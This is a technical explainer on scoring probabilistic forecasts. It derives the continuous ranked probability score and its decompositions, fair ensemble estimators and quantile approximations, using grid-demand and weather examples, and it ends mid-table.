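# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts: the continuous ranked probability score, Kupiec's coverage test and the Diebold-Mariano test

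## What a probabilistic forecast says and the three questions asked of it

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution for a quantity nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next year's inflation. A point forecast gives one number, while a probabilistic forecast also gives the chance that the outcome lands near that number or far from it. A grid operator needs those chances to decide how much spare capacity to hold. Weather services, central banks and risk managers also use such forecasts, and they all need ways to check them against the outcomes.

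Three tools are often used to evaluate probabilistic forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how close a forecast distribution is to the actual outcome. Kupiec's test, which the economist Paul Kupiec published in 1995, checks whether outcomes fall outside prediction intervals at the stated rate. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the same year, checks whether one forecaster's lower average loss could be due to chance.

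### The forms a forecast takes

A forecaster can predict the demand on a regional grid at 6 p.m. tomorrow by naming a family of distributions and its parameters, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 8,000 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 500 MW. This is the predictive distribution, F. For any value x, F(x) is the probability that the outcome, y, will be at most x.

The other forms of forecast can be derived from F. The 0.9 quantile, about 8,641 MW, is the value that demand will stay below with probability 0.9. The range from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, 7,178 to 8,822 MW, is a 90% prediction interval. A large enough sample of random values drawn from F contains nearly the same information as F.

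In practice, forecasters often start from one of these other forms and never write down a formula for F. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), for example, issues quantiles. According to AEMO's *Load forecasting in pre-dispatch and STPASA*, its system produces new demand forecasts every half-hour, at 10%, 50% and 90% "probability of exceedance". Demand has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 10% forecast, so that forecast is the 0.9 quantile. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) uses quantiles because they don't require the forecaster to assume a shape for the distribution. But a handful of quantiles leaves gaps. To get the probability that demand on one grid would exceed 150 MW, *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (2026) had to draw straight lines between neighbouring quantiles and read the probability off the resulting curve.

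Weather services mostly issue samples, called ensembles. They run a numerical model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and each run is one member. Samples also suit users who care about a whole path. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) first forecast the power draw of a 448-processor computing cluster as nine quantiles for each hour of the next day. Those quantiles do not determine how the errors of successive hours are related, so the researchers converted them into 200 sampled trajectories before calculating how much reserve power to hold.

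### Why one outcome settles so little

If demand tomorrow turns out to be 8,900 MW, above the top of the 90% interval, the forecast may still have been perfect, because under a correct distribution demand exceeds the 0.95 quantile one day in twenty. AEMO's *2024 forecast accuracy report* (2024) records that the summer's maximum demand in Queensland exceeded the 10% probability-of-exceedance forecast. Demand should exceed a correct forecast of that kind in about one summer in ten, so a single summer is weak evidence against the forecaster if demand exceeds the forecast and weak evidence in favour if it doesn't. A single outcome refutes a distribution only if the forecaster had called that outcome impossible.

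An evaluator can't repeat the experiment, because each day happens only once and has its own forecast, so each distribution is matched with exactly one outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the problem as a mismatch, since the forecasts are distributions, the observations are numbers, and the true distribution behind each observation stays hypothetical. The evaluator therefore has to judge the forecasts together, from a long list of forecast-outcome pairs.

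### Calibration and sharpness

The first property to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives the standard example. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other announced probability. For quantiles, the evaluator compares the share of outcomes below each quantile with the quantile's level. For 90% intervals, nine outcomes in ten should fall inside.

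Calibration alone is easy to achieve and may be of little use. Gneiting and colleagues show this with a simulation that, in each of 10,000 rounds, draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. The "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated in the sense of coverage, since their 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds, respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

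The difference in width is a difference in sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so an evaluator can measure it before the outcomes are known. It has no value by itself, because anyone can issue a very narrow interval. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing, among calibrated forecasters, the one with the tightest distributions.

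The data-centre forecasts show why calibration has to be checked before sharpness. Yao and colleagues compared two day-ahead methods, one built on boosted decision trees and the other on a neural network. The tree-based method was much sharper, with 90% intervals that averaged 5.4 kilowatts (kW) wide, against 10.9 kW for the network. But its intervals contained only 63.4% of outcomes, against 87.6% for the network. Most of the training data predated a rise in the cluster's use, and the narrow intervals fit the smaller errors of that earlier period.

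Gneiting and colleagues called their principle a conjecture and left open which notion of calibration it needed. Pohle (2020) recounts in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that Alexander Tsyplakov proved it in 2011 for a demanding notion called autocalibration. Under autocalibration, whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow it. Tsyplakov also questioned how useful the result was, because real forecasts almost never meet that standard.

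Adding a third forecaster to Pohle's own simulation shows the problem. This forecaster sees μ with some noise, takes the noisy reading at face value and issues a normal distribution with variance 1 around it. If the noise has variance 0.5, the forecaster's errors have variance 1.5, and the 90% intervals contain only about 82% of outcomes. The principle as stated rules out this forecaster and keeps the climatological one, who has no information about the particular day. Many users would prefer the noisy forecaster, and to justify that choice they need a measure that weighs the two properties against each other.

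### Scoring rules and honesty

A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution and an outcome and returns a number, which in this report is always a loss. The evaluator averages the losses over many occasions and prefers the forecaster with the lower average.

Under some scoring rules, a forecaster can lower their expected loss by reporting something other than what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

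Brier's solution for yes-or-no events was the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and r the probability they report. The expected losses under the Brier score and under the absolute difference are:

Brier score: p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Absolute error: p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

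On the first line, only (r − p)² depends on the report, and it is smallest at r = p, so the forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting p. The second line is linear in r, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, reporting 100% instead of 70% raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30. Lindgren proves in general that expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the forecaster's distribution, and for a yes-or-no event the median is 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even.

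The same fault in a score for continuous quantities can make forecasts much worse. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 two-day-ahead forecasts of air pressure from a five-member weather ensemble whose spread was too small. Its typical error was 1.55 times its typical spread. They multiplied the spread by an adjustable factor and found the factor that gave the best result under each score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score, both of which are strictly proper. It was 0.05 under a score equal to the forecast density at the outcome, which sounds reasonable but is improper. Tuning the system by that score would have removed nearly all the remaining spread from an ensemble that was already overconfident.

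The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened or, for a continuous quantity, of the density at the outcome. The loss from misplaced certainty has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome zero probability or density. Forecasters get no credit for near misses, since only the probability or density at the outcome counts. In Pohle's example with noise of variance 0.5, the noisy forecaster, who is overconfident but informed, has an expected loss of 1.67 and does better than the climatological forecaster, whose expected loss is 1.77. The order reverses when the noise variance is above about 0.69.

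Forecasts that consist of quantiles need a loss of their own, the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, it is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 90 when the outcome is 100 MW above the forecast q and 10 when it is 100 MW below. Raising q by 1 MW reduces the loss by 0.9 if the outcome is above q and increases it by 0.1 if the outcome is below. These effects balance when outcomes below q are nine times as likely as outcomes above it, which makes q the 0.9 quantile. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) point out in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* that the loss is then half the absolute error. Absolute error is therefore a sound way to judge a forecast of the median, but not a probability.

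### Three questions and their tools

One of the three questions is how good the forecast is, and the CRPS measures this with one number per forecast. It is the squared difference between F and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all values. Lower scores are better, and a near miss scores better than a distant one. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and has the same unit as the outcome. For the data-centre forecasts, the CRPS was 1.746 kW for the tree-based method and 1.462 kW for the network, so the extra sharpness of the tree-based forecasts did not make up for their overconfidence.

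Kupiec's test checks whether the stated uncertainty is right on average, which a low CRPS does not show. For a 90% interval, it counts the outcomes that fall outside and compares their share with the expected 10%. Pohle objects that coverage tests assess only a form of calibration and not how much information the forecasts hold, so an evaluator who relies on them alone may settle for an inferior forecaster. The climatological forecaster, for example, would pass Kupiec's test even though its average CRPS in the simulation was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

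The network's advantage of 0.284 kW also depends on luck, because it comes from two particular months and another two would have given a different figure. Yao and colleagues trained the network three times from different random starts and found that its CRPS hardly changed, but this measures the randomness of training, not of the outcomes. The Diebold-Mariano test addresses the randomness of the outcomes. It takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses on each occasion and tests whether the average difference is large compared with its uncertainty. Using differences matters because both forecasters are scored on the same easy and hard days. Allowing for correlation over time also matters, because a day-ahead forecast issued every hour shares most of its target hours with the one before it, so 1,440 such forecasts provide far less evidence than 1,440 independent ones.

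Both tests check a claim called the null hypothesis. In Kupiec's test, the claim is that the probability of a miss equals the stated one, and in the Diebold-Mariano test, it is that the two expected losses are equal. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose an evaluator has 100 independent 90% intervals and decides to reject the null hypothesis if 16 or more of them miss. If the true miss rate is 10%, this happens about 4% of the time. This false alarm rate is the size of the test, and it is also the p-value of a result of exactly 16 misses. If the true miss rate is 15%, the rule rejects the null hypothesis only about 43% of the time, which is the test's power against this particular error.

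## How the CRPS works and what it rewards

The CRPS extends the Brier score from a single yes-or-no event to a whole distribution. A forecast distribution for tomorrow's demand gives a probability that demand will be at most x, for every level x, such as 7,500 MW. Once the outcome is known, each of these probabilities has a Brier score, and the CRPS is the integral of those scores over x. James Matheson and Robert Winkler published the score in *Management Science* in 1976. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it also arose as the limit of an older score for ordered categories, the ranked probability score, which explains the name.

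### Three forms of one score

Let 1{y ≤ x} equal 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Let q(τ) be the forecast's quantile at level τ, and let X and X′ be two independent random draws from F. The CRPS then has three equivalent forms:

Threshold form: ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Quantile form: 2 ∫ (pinball loss of q(τ) at level τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Distance form: E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

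Suppose a forecaster gives demand a 50% chance of being 7,900 MW and a 50% chance of being 8,300 MW, and it turns out to be 8,000 MW. In the threshold form, F differs from the step function by 0.5 between 7,900 and 8,300 MW, so the score is 0.5² × 400 = 100 MW. In the quantile form, the quantile is 7,900 MW for levels τ below 0.5, where the pinball loss of 100τ integrates to 12.5, and 8,300 MW for levels above 0.5, where the loss of 300(1 − τ) integrates to 37.5. The score is twice the total, which is again 100 MW. In the distance form, a draw is on average 200 MW from the outcome. Two independent draws are 400 MW apart half the time and equal otherwise, so their average distance is also 200 MW. Subtracting half of this from the first average gives 200 − 100 = 100 MW.

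The threshold and quantile forms agree because they slice the same region, between the curve of F and the step at y, in different directions. The threshold form cuts it into vertical strips and squares the height of each. The quantile form cuts it into horizontal strips, and the strip at level τ has length |y − q(τ)|. Since h² is the integral of 2τ from 0 to h, squaring the heights gives each horizontal strip to the left of the outcome a weight of 2τ. By the same argument, strips to the right have a weight of 2(1 − τ). These weights are twice those in the pinball loss. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, credit the quantile form to a 2007 paper by Francesco Laio and Stefania Tamea.

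The distance form follows from the threshold form in a few lines. The distance between two numbers a and b is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them, and these are the thresholds at which 1{a ≤ x} and 1{b ≤ x} differ. So

|a − b| = ∫ (1{a ≤ x} − 1{b ≤ x})² dx.

Now put the random draw X in place of a and the outcome y in place of b, and average over X. The average of 1{X ≤ x} is F(x), and the square of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the quantity itself, so

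E|X − y| = ∫ (F(x) − 2F(x)1{y ≤ x} + 1{y ≤ x}) dx.

The same step with two draws gives

E|X − X′| = ∫ 2F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx.

Subtracting half of the second expression from the first gives the integrand F(x)² − 2F(x)1{y ≤ x} + 1{y ≤ x}, which equals (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})².

In the distance form, the CRPS is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Without the subtracted term, forecasters would do best by reporting their median with no spread, because the median minimizes expected absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar failure in a seemingly natural alternative to the CRPS, the squared distance between each quantile and the outcome, integrated over all quantile levels. That score is improper, and forecasters do best under it by reporting their mean as a certainty.

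### Why the honest forecast wins

Suppose the outcome Y really follows a distribution G. At each threshold x, the event "Y is at most x" has probability G(x), and the forecaster reports F(x). The expected Brier score is therefore (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)), and integrating over x gives

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

*Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) calls the first integral the divergence and the second the entropy. Only the divergence depends on the report. It is never negative, and it is zero only if F and G are the same distribution. Reporting G is therefore the only way to minimize the expected CRPS, so the CRPS is strictly proper.

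The entropy is the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and it equals half the average distance between two independent outcomes. Dombry and Zaoui use it to decide when a model should abstain from forecasting. On a dataset of concrete samples, a random-forest model had a mean CRPS of 3.55 when it forecast every case and 2.61 when it forecast only the half with the lowest estimated entropy.

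Strict propriety requires a finite mean, which some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy, don't have. If the outcome follows one of them, every report, including the honest one, has an infinite expected loss, so the honest report is no better than any other. The distance form is also undefined for such a forecast, because it becomes infinity minus infinity.

### The score of a normal forecast

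For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean,

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. The first two terms in the brackets come from E|X − y|. The last comes from the refund: the difference between two draws is normal with standard deviation σ√2, so its average size is 2σ/√π, and half of that is σ/√π.

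If the outcome equals the mean, z is 0 and the first term vanishes, so the score is (0.798 − 0.564)σ = 0.234σ. The score is above zero because the forecaster gave some probability to other values. If the outcome is two standard deviations from the mean, the score is (1.909 + 0.108 − 0.564)σ = 1.453σ. For the demand forecast with a standard deviation of 500 MW, the two scores are 117 MW and 726 MW.

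The distance form also shows how much misjudging the spread worsens the score on average. If the true standard deviation is s and the forecaster reports the right mean with a standard deviation of σ, the expected CRPS is √(2/π)·√(σ² + s²) − σ/√π. The table uses a true standard deviation of 500 MW and also includes a forecaster with the right spread but the wrong mean.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Excess over the honest forecast |
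|---|---|---|
| Honest: right mean, σ = 500 MW | 282 MW | – |
| Right mean, σ halved to 250 MW | 305 MW | 8% |
| Mean wrong by 250 MW, σ = 500 MW | 317 MW | 12% |
| Right mean, σ doubled to 1,000 MW | 328 MW | 16% |
| Right mean, no spread at all | 399 MW | 41% |

Under the CRPS, the expected penalty for doubling the spread is exactly twice that for halving it. The divergence is symmetric, so forecasting a spread of 250 MW when the true spread is 500 MW incurs the same penalty as the reverse, and doubling both spreads doubles the penalty. The logarithmic score reverses the order, with an expected penalty of 0.81 for halving the spread and 0.32 for doubling it. The correct forecast has the best expected score under both rules, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data removes such differences, and that the evaluator therefore has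 to choose a score that suits the application.

Forecast developers also use the normal case for diagnosis. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, by Leutbecher and Haiden, describes a method from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that approximates a sample of forecasts and observations by a normal model. The approximation makes it easier to see why two sets of forecasts have different scores.

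### Units, point forecasts and large errors

A point forecast is a distribution that puts all its probability on one number, m. Its F is a step from 0 to 1 at m, and the outcome y has the same kind of step at y. The two steps differ by 1 between m and y and are equal elsewhere, so the CRPS is |m − y|, the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore compare a point forecast with a full distribution in the same unit. Changing the unit, say from megawatts to kilowatts, multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. But scores tend to be larger for quantities that vary widely, so an average over many grids can depend mostly on the largest ones.

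Differentiating the threshold form of the CRPS with respect to the outcome y gives F(y)² − (1 − F(y))² = 2F(y) − 1. This derivative is zero at the median of the forecast and always lies between −1 and 1, so each further megawatt of error adds at most one megawatt to the score, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ and an outcome far from the mean, the CRPS is approximately the absolute error minus 0.564σ.

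The logarithmic score of a normal forecast contains the term z²/2, which grows with the square of the error.

| Distance from the mean | CRPS | Rise in the logarithmic score from z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234σ | 0 |
| 1σ | 0.602σ | 0.5 |
| 2σ | 1.453σ | 2 |
| 4σ | 3.436σ | 8 |
| 6σ | 5.436σ | 18 |

When the outcome moves from four to six standard deviations from the mean of a normal forecast, the CRPS rises by 58% and the logarithmic penalty more than doubles. A single extreme outcome can therefore decide a comparison by logarithmic score but would have only a small effect on a comparison by CRPS. Whether this lower sensitivity is an advantage depends on the user, because it protects the average CRPS from a faulty measurement but also gives only a mild penalty to a forecaster who treated a disaster as impossible.

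The two scores can also be lowest at different outcomes for the same forecast. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, plot both scores for a skewed forecast, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1.5. The logarithmic score is lowest at the peak of the density, 1.5, and the CRPS is lowest at the median, about 2.5. As the outcome approaches zero, the forecast density also approaches zero and the logarithmic score grows without limit, while the CRPS rises only to 1.875.

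### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A mean CRPS doesn't explain why a forecaster did well or badly. Meteorologists split it into three parts, following a decomposition of the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the Brier version in two steps. Let p be the announced probability, o the outcome coded as 0 or 1, and c the frequency of the event on occasions when the forecaster announces p. Grouping the occasions by p splits the mean score into the squared gap between p and c and the variance of o within the groups. The variance within groups is the total variance of o minus the variance of c between groups. So

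E(p − o)² = E(p − c)² − Var(c) + Var(o),

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

For the CRPS, let C be the distribution of outcomes when the forecaster issues F. Reliability is the average divergence between F and C, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average divergence between C and the climatological distribution, which is the distribution of all the outcomes. Uncertainty is the entropy of the climatological distribution, so it depends only on the outcomes.

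The ideal, noisy and climatological forecasters from the simulation examples illustrate the parts. With noise of variance 0.5, the expected values are:

| Forecaster | Mean CRPS | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Noisy | 0.697 | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.798 |
| Climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |

The noisy forecaster gets a lower CRPS than the climatological one because its information lowers the score by more than its overconfidence raises it. Moving each reading a third of the way towards the long-run mean and widening the standard deviation from 1 to 1.15 would remove the reliability term and lower the noisy forecaster's score to 0.651. Lowering it further, to 0.564, would require a better instrument.

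C is hard to estimate from real data because a forecaster rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. In 2005, Guillem Candille and Olivier Talagrand proposed estimating it directly by grouping occasions with identical forecasts. If every forecast is unique, each group contains one occasion, and the estimate of C is just that day's outcome. The recalibrated forecasts then look perfect, and the method attributes the entire score to poor reliability.

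Hans Hersbach's version for ensembles, published in 2000, avoids this by pooling all the occasions. In a sorted ensemble of 50 members, values in the gap between the 40th and 41st should lie above the outcome 80% of the time. Hersbach adds up the lengths of this gap over all the forecasts and finds the share of the total that lies above the outcome. The squared difference between that share and 80%, weighted by the average width of the gap, is one term of the reliability sum. Resolution is whatever makes the three parts add up, and Arnold and colleagues show that it can be negative. Leutbecher (2016) warns in *Ensemble Verification II* that although the mean CRPS of two regions together is the weighted average of their separate means, their reliability and resolution don't combine that way.

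Arnold and colleagues propose a replacement that never produces negative parts when the same data are used to recalibrate and score the forecasts. Their method searches for the recalibrated distributions with the lowest mean CRPS, under one restriction. If one original forecast gives at least as high a chance as another of exceeding every threshold, its recalibrated version must do so too. This restriction stops the method from copying the outcomes, but only if enough of the forecasts can be ordered this way. Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations never can be, so in such cases the researchers compare the distributions only over a bounded range.

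The size of the reliability term depends heavily on the decomposition method. For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport from a 52-member ECMWF ensemble, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty term was 1.21 mm. Arnold and colleagues found a reliability term of 0.08 mm with a slightly modified Hersbach method, 0.16 mm by splitting the Brier score at each threshold, 0.18 mm by splitting the pinball loss at each level and 0.34 mm with their own method. An evaluator can compare forecasters using one method, but a statement such as "a tenth of the loss is miscalibration" means little without the method's name.

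The split can still explain differences between forecasters if it is used consistently. In the same study, which covered Frankfurt and three other European cities, scores worsened at longer forecast horizons because resolution fell. The raw ensembles had high resolution but poor reliability. Statistical correction improved the total score. Methods that assumed a fixed distribution shape kept more of the resolution, while flexible methods achieved better reliability.

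In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) used the split to compare AI weather models with ECMWF's physical model over Africa. They recalibrated every model before comparing scores, since a forecasting centre can correct much of the miscalibration. The AI models' median improvement over the physical model was about 5%, though the physical model did better in dry, high areas. After recalibration, GraphCast, an AI model that issues a single number, performed about as well as the AI ensemble FGN over the period both covered, although FGN was better at longer horizons. These results apply to centres that recalibrate, because the score of a raw forecast also includes the reliability loss.

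### Skill scores

A mean CRPS of 0.75 mm is hard to judge alone, because rain is easier to predict in some places than in others. A skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast on the same occasions:

skill = 1 − (mean CRPS of the forecast) / (mean CRPS of the reference).

Skill is positive when the forecast improves on the reference and negative when it is worse (*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, 2026). If the reference is the climatological distribution of the same outcomes, its CRPS is the uncertainty term, and skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The Frankfurt ensemble's skill is 1 − 0.75/1.21 = 0.38.

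A skill of 1 would require a forecaster to predict every outcome exactly and with certainty. The ideal forecaster in the simulation has a skill of only 0.29, although nobody with the same information could do better. Skill also depends on the reference forecast. If the reference ignores the seasons, a forecaster gains skill just by knowing that it is winter.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. This happens because the reference's loss in the denominator also depends on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator computes skill from a single yes-or-no forecast, using the Brier score and a reference probability of 10%. The reference's loss is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's own loss counts 81 times as heavily when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% maximizes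 expected skill by reporting about 1.2%. Murphy showed for the Brier score that the gain from this hedging disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. The evaluator should therefore average the losses over many forecasts before taking the ratio, rather than average the skill of individual forecasts.

In a 2014 note, ECMWF described the CRPS skill score as one of its principal headline scores and argued that it has a practical interpretation in terms of decisions. In one such interpretation, a user can pay c to avoid a loss of 1 if demand exceeds x. The user should pay whenever the forecast probability p of exceeding x is above c. Compared with perfect foresight, paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary wastes c, and going without protection that turns out to be needed wastes 1 − c. If users' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average waste is p²/2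 when demand stays at or below x and (1 − p)²/2 when it exceeds x, which is half the Brier score. Integrating over x gives half the CRPS. The score therefore suits a population of users whose thresholds and costs are spread evenly, but it can mislead a user who cares only about extremes.

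## Computing the CRPS from ensembles, samples and quantiles

When a forecast consists of m model runs or simulated draws, the simplest way to score it is to treat these numbers, x₁ to xₘ, as the whole forecast and give each a probability of 1/m. Putting that distribution into the distance form of the CRPS gives the plug-in estimator:

plug-in CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The double sum runs over all m² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself.

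Suppose the members are 1, 2 and 4 and the outcome is 3. The members' distances from the outcome are 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/3. The distances between pairs of members are 1, 2 and 3, and each appears twice in the double sum, which is therefore 12. Dividing by 2 × 9 gives 2/3, so the score is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, or about 0.667.

Comparing every pair is slow for large samples, since 10,000 draws form about 50 million pairs. Jordan and colleagues avoid this in their software by sorting the members first. The i-th smallest of m members is above i − 1 others and below m − i others, so the sum of the distances between pairs adds its value i − 1 times and subtracts it m − i times. For 1, 2 and 4, the sum is −2 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 6, which matches the total of the three distances, 1 + 2 + 3. Sorting 10,000 numbers takes about 130,000 comparisons, and a single pass through the sorted list then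 gives the sum.

The sorted version also shows that the plug-in score is exactly twice the average pinball loss when the i-th smallest member is treated as a forecast of the quantile at level (i − ½)/m. In the example, 1, 2 and 4 are forecasts of the 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 quantiles. Their pinball losses are 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167, and twice their average is again 0.667.

### Why small ensembles score worse

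Of the m² pairs in the double sum, m pair a member with itself and have a distance of zero. If the members are independent draws from F, each of the other m(m − 1) pairs has the same expected distance, D. The subtracted term therefore averages ½D(m − 1)/m instead of ½D, which makes the plug-in score too high by D/(2m) on average.

An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is D/2, so the plug-in estimator with m members multiplies it by 1 + 1/m. For the honest demand forecast, this raises the expected score from 282 MW to 310 MW with ten members and to 288 MW with 50. The overconfident forecaster who halves the spread would have an expected score of 308 MW with 50 members, which is better than the honest forecaster's score with ten.

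The remedy is to divide by the number of pairs of different members, m(m − 1), instead of m²:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

In the example, the second term becomes 12/(2 × 3 × 2) = 1, and the score falls from 0.667 to 0.333. This correction for the CRPS goes back to Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008). *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) shows that the two versions differ by 1/(2m) times the average distance between different members. An evaluator who has the members can therefore convert one score into the other without knowing the outcome.

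*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) calls a score fair if its expected value is lowest when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome, so forecasters have no incentive to draw them from a different one. The Brier score is not fair for a one-member ensemble. If an event has a 25% chance, a member drawn from the outcome's distribution predicts it a quarter of the time and has an expected score of 0.375, while a member that never predicts it has a better expected score of 0.25.

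The plug-in CRPS has the same fault. Ferro found the ensemble spread that gives the lowest expected score for a normally distributed outcome. This spread was 0.38 of the true spread with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 with 50. Under the fair score, the best spread equals the true spread for any ensemble of at least two members. No useful fair score exists for a single member.

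The correction is modest for ensembles of the usual size. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered ECMWF's score from 51 to 49 mm per month and Météo-France's from 42 to 39, so their order stayed the same. Zamo and Naveau scored a 21-member Canadian ensemble on wind speed at one location in France. Its average CRPS for 2011 was about 0.75 m/s with the plug-in version and 0.70 m/s with the fair one.

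### Scoring the ensemble or the distribution behind it

The right version depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. A user who has only 50 members has to base decisions on them, and can't see the distribution that produced them. For this reason the Python package scoringrules uses the plug-in version by default, according to its page *Ensemble forecasts*. The same page notes a drawback, which is that treating the members as the whole forecast gives zero probability to any outcome above the highest member or below the lowest. Few forecasters intend this.

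Ferro considers that reading usually inappropriate because most people who issue an ensemble mean it as a sample. He recommends the fair score whenever users will treat the ensemble as a sample, for example by fitting a smooth distribution to its members. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a similar correction for the logarithmic score and recommends correcting when the ensembles differ in size or when the underlying distribution is of interest. Research comparisons often meet one of these conditions. But a weather service deciding whether to pay for 50 runs instead of 10 needs the plug-in score. The fair score has the same expected value for both, so it can't show how much the extra runs improve the forecast.

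The fair score also assumes that the members are independent draws. Ferro shows that no single useful score is fair for every kind of dependence between members. An evaluator who knows the correlation in advance can sometimes correct for it, but estimating it from the ensemble being scored makes the score unfair again. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, Google DeepMind's AI weather ensemble. Each 56-member forecast came from four separately trained networks, with exactly 14 members from each. Because this fixed quota makes the members dependent, the paper reports the plug-in score. The comparison model also had 56 members, so neither had an advantage in size.

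Both versions are noisy for a single forecast. In simulations with a fixed outcome, Zamo and Naveau found errors as large as 10% of the true score even with several hundred members. The noise largely averages out over many forecasts, while the bias of the plug-in version remains.

### Scores from a grid of quantiles

If a forecast consists of quantiles, the evaluator can approximate the CRPS by twice the average pinball loss over the available levels. Ziel and Berk (2019) note in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that this approximation converges to the CRPS as an evenly spaced grid becomes finer. In practice the grid is often coarse, commonly the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9.

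The nine deciles don't describe the shape of the forecast below the 0.1 quantile or above the 0.9 quantile. Suppose two forecasters issue the same deciles for tomorrow's demand, but one rules out demand above 9,000 MW and the other gives it a 5% chance. Their decile scores will be identical whatever the demand turns out to be, although their CRPS values will differ.

Leaving out the tails also makes the average over the nine deciles too high, because expected pinball losses are largest near the median and shrink towards the extremes. The table shows the effect for the honest demand forecast and the overconfident one with half the spread.

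| Levels | Honest, σ = 500 MW | Overconfident, σ = 250 MW | Penalty for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels (exact CRPS) | 282 MW | 305 MW | 8% |
| 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 309 MW | 329 MW | 6% |
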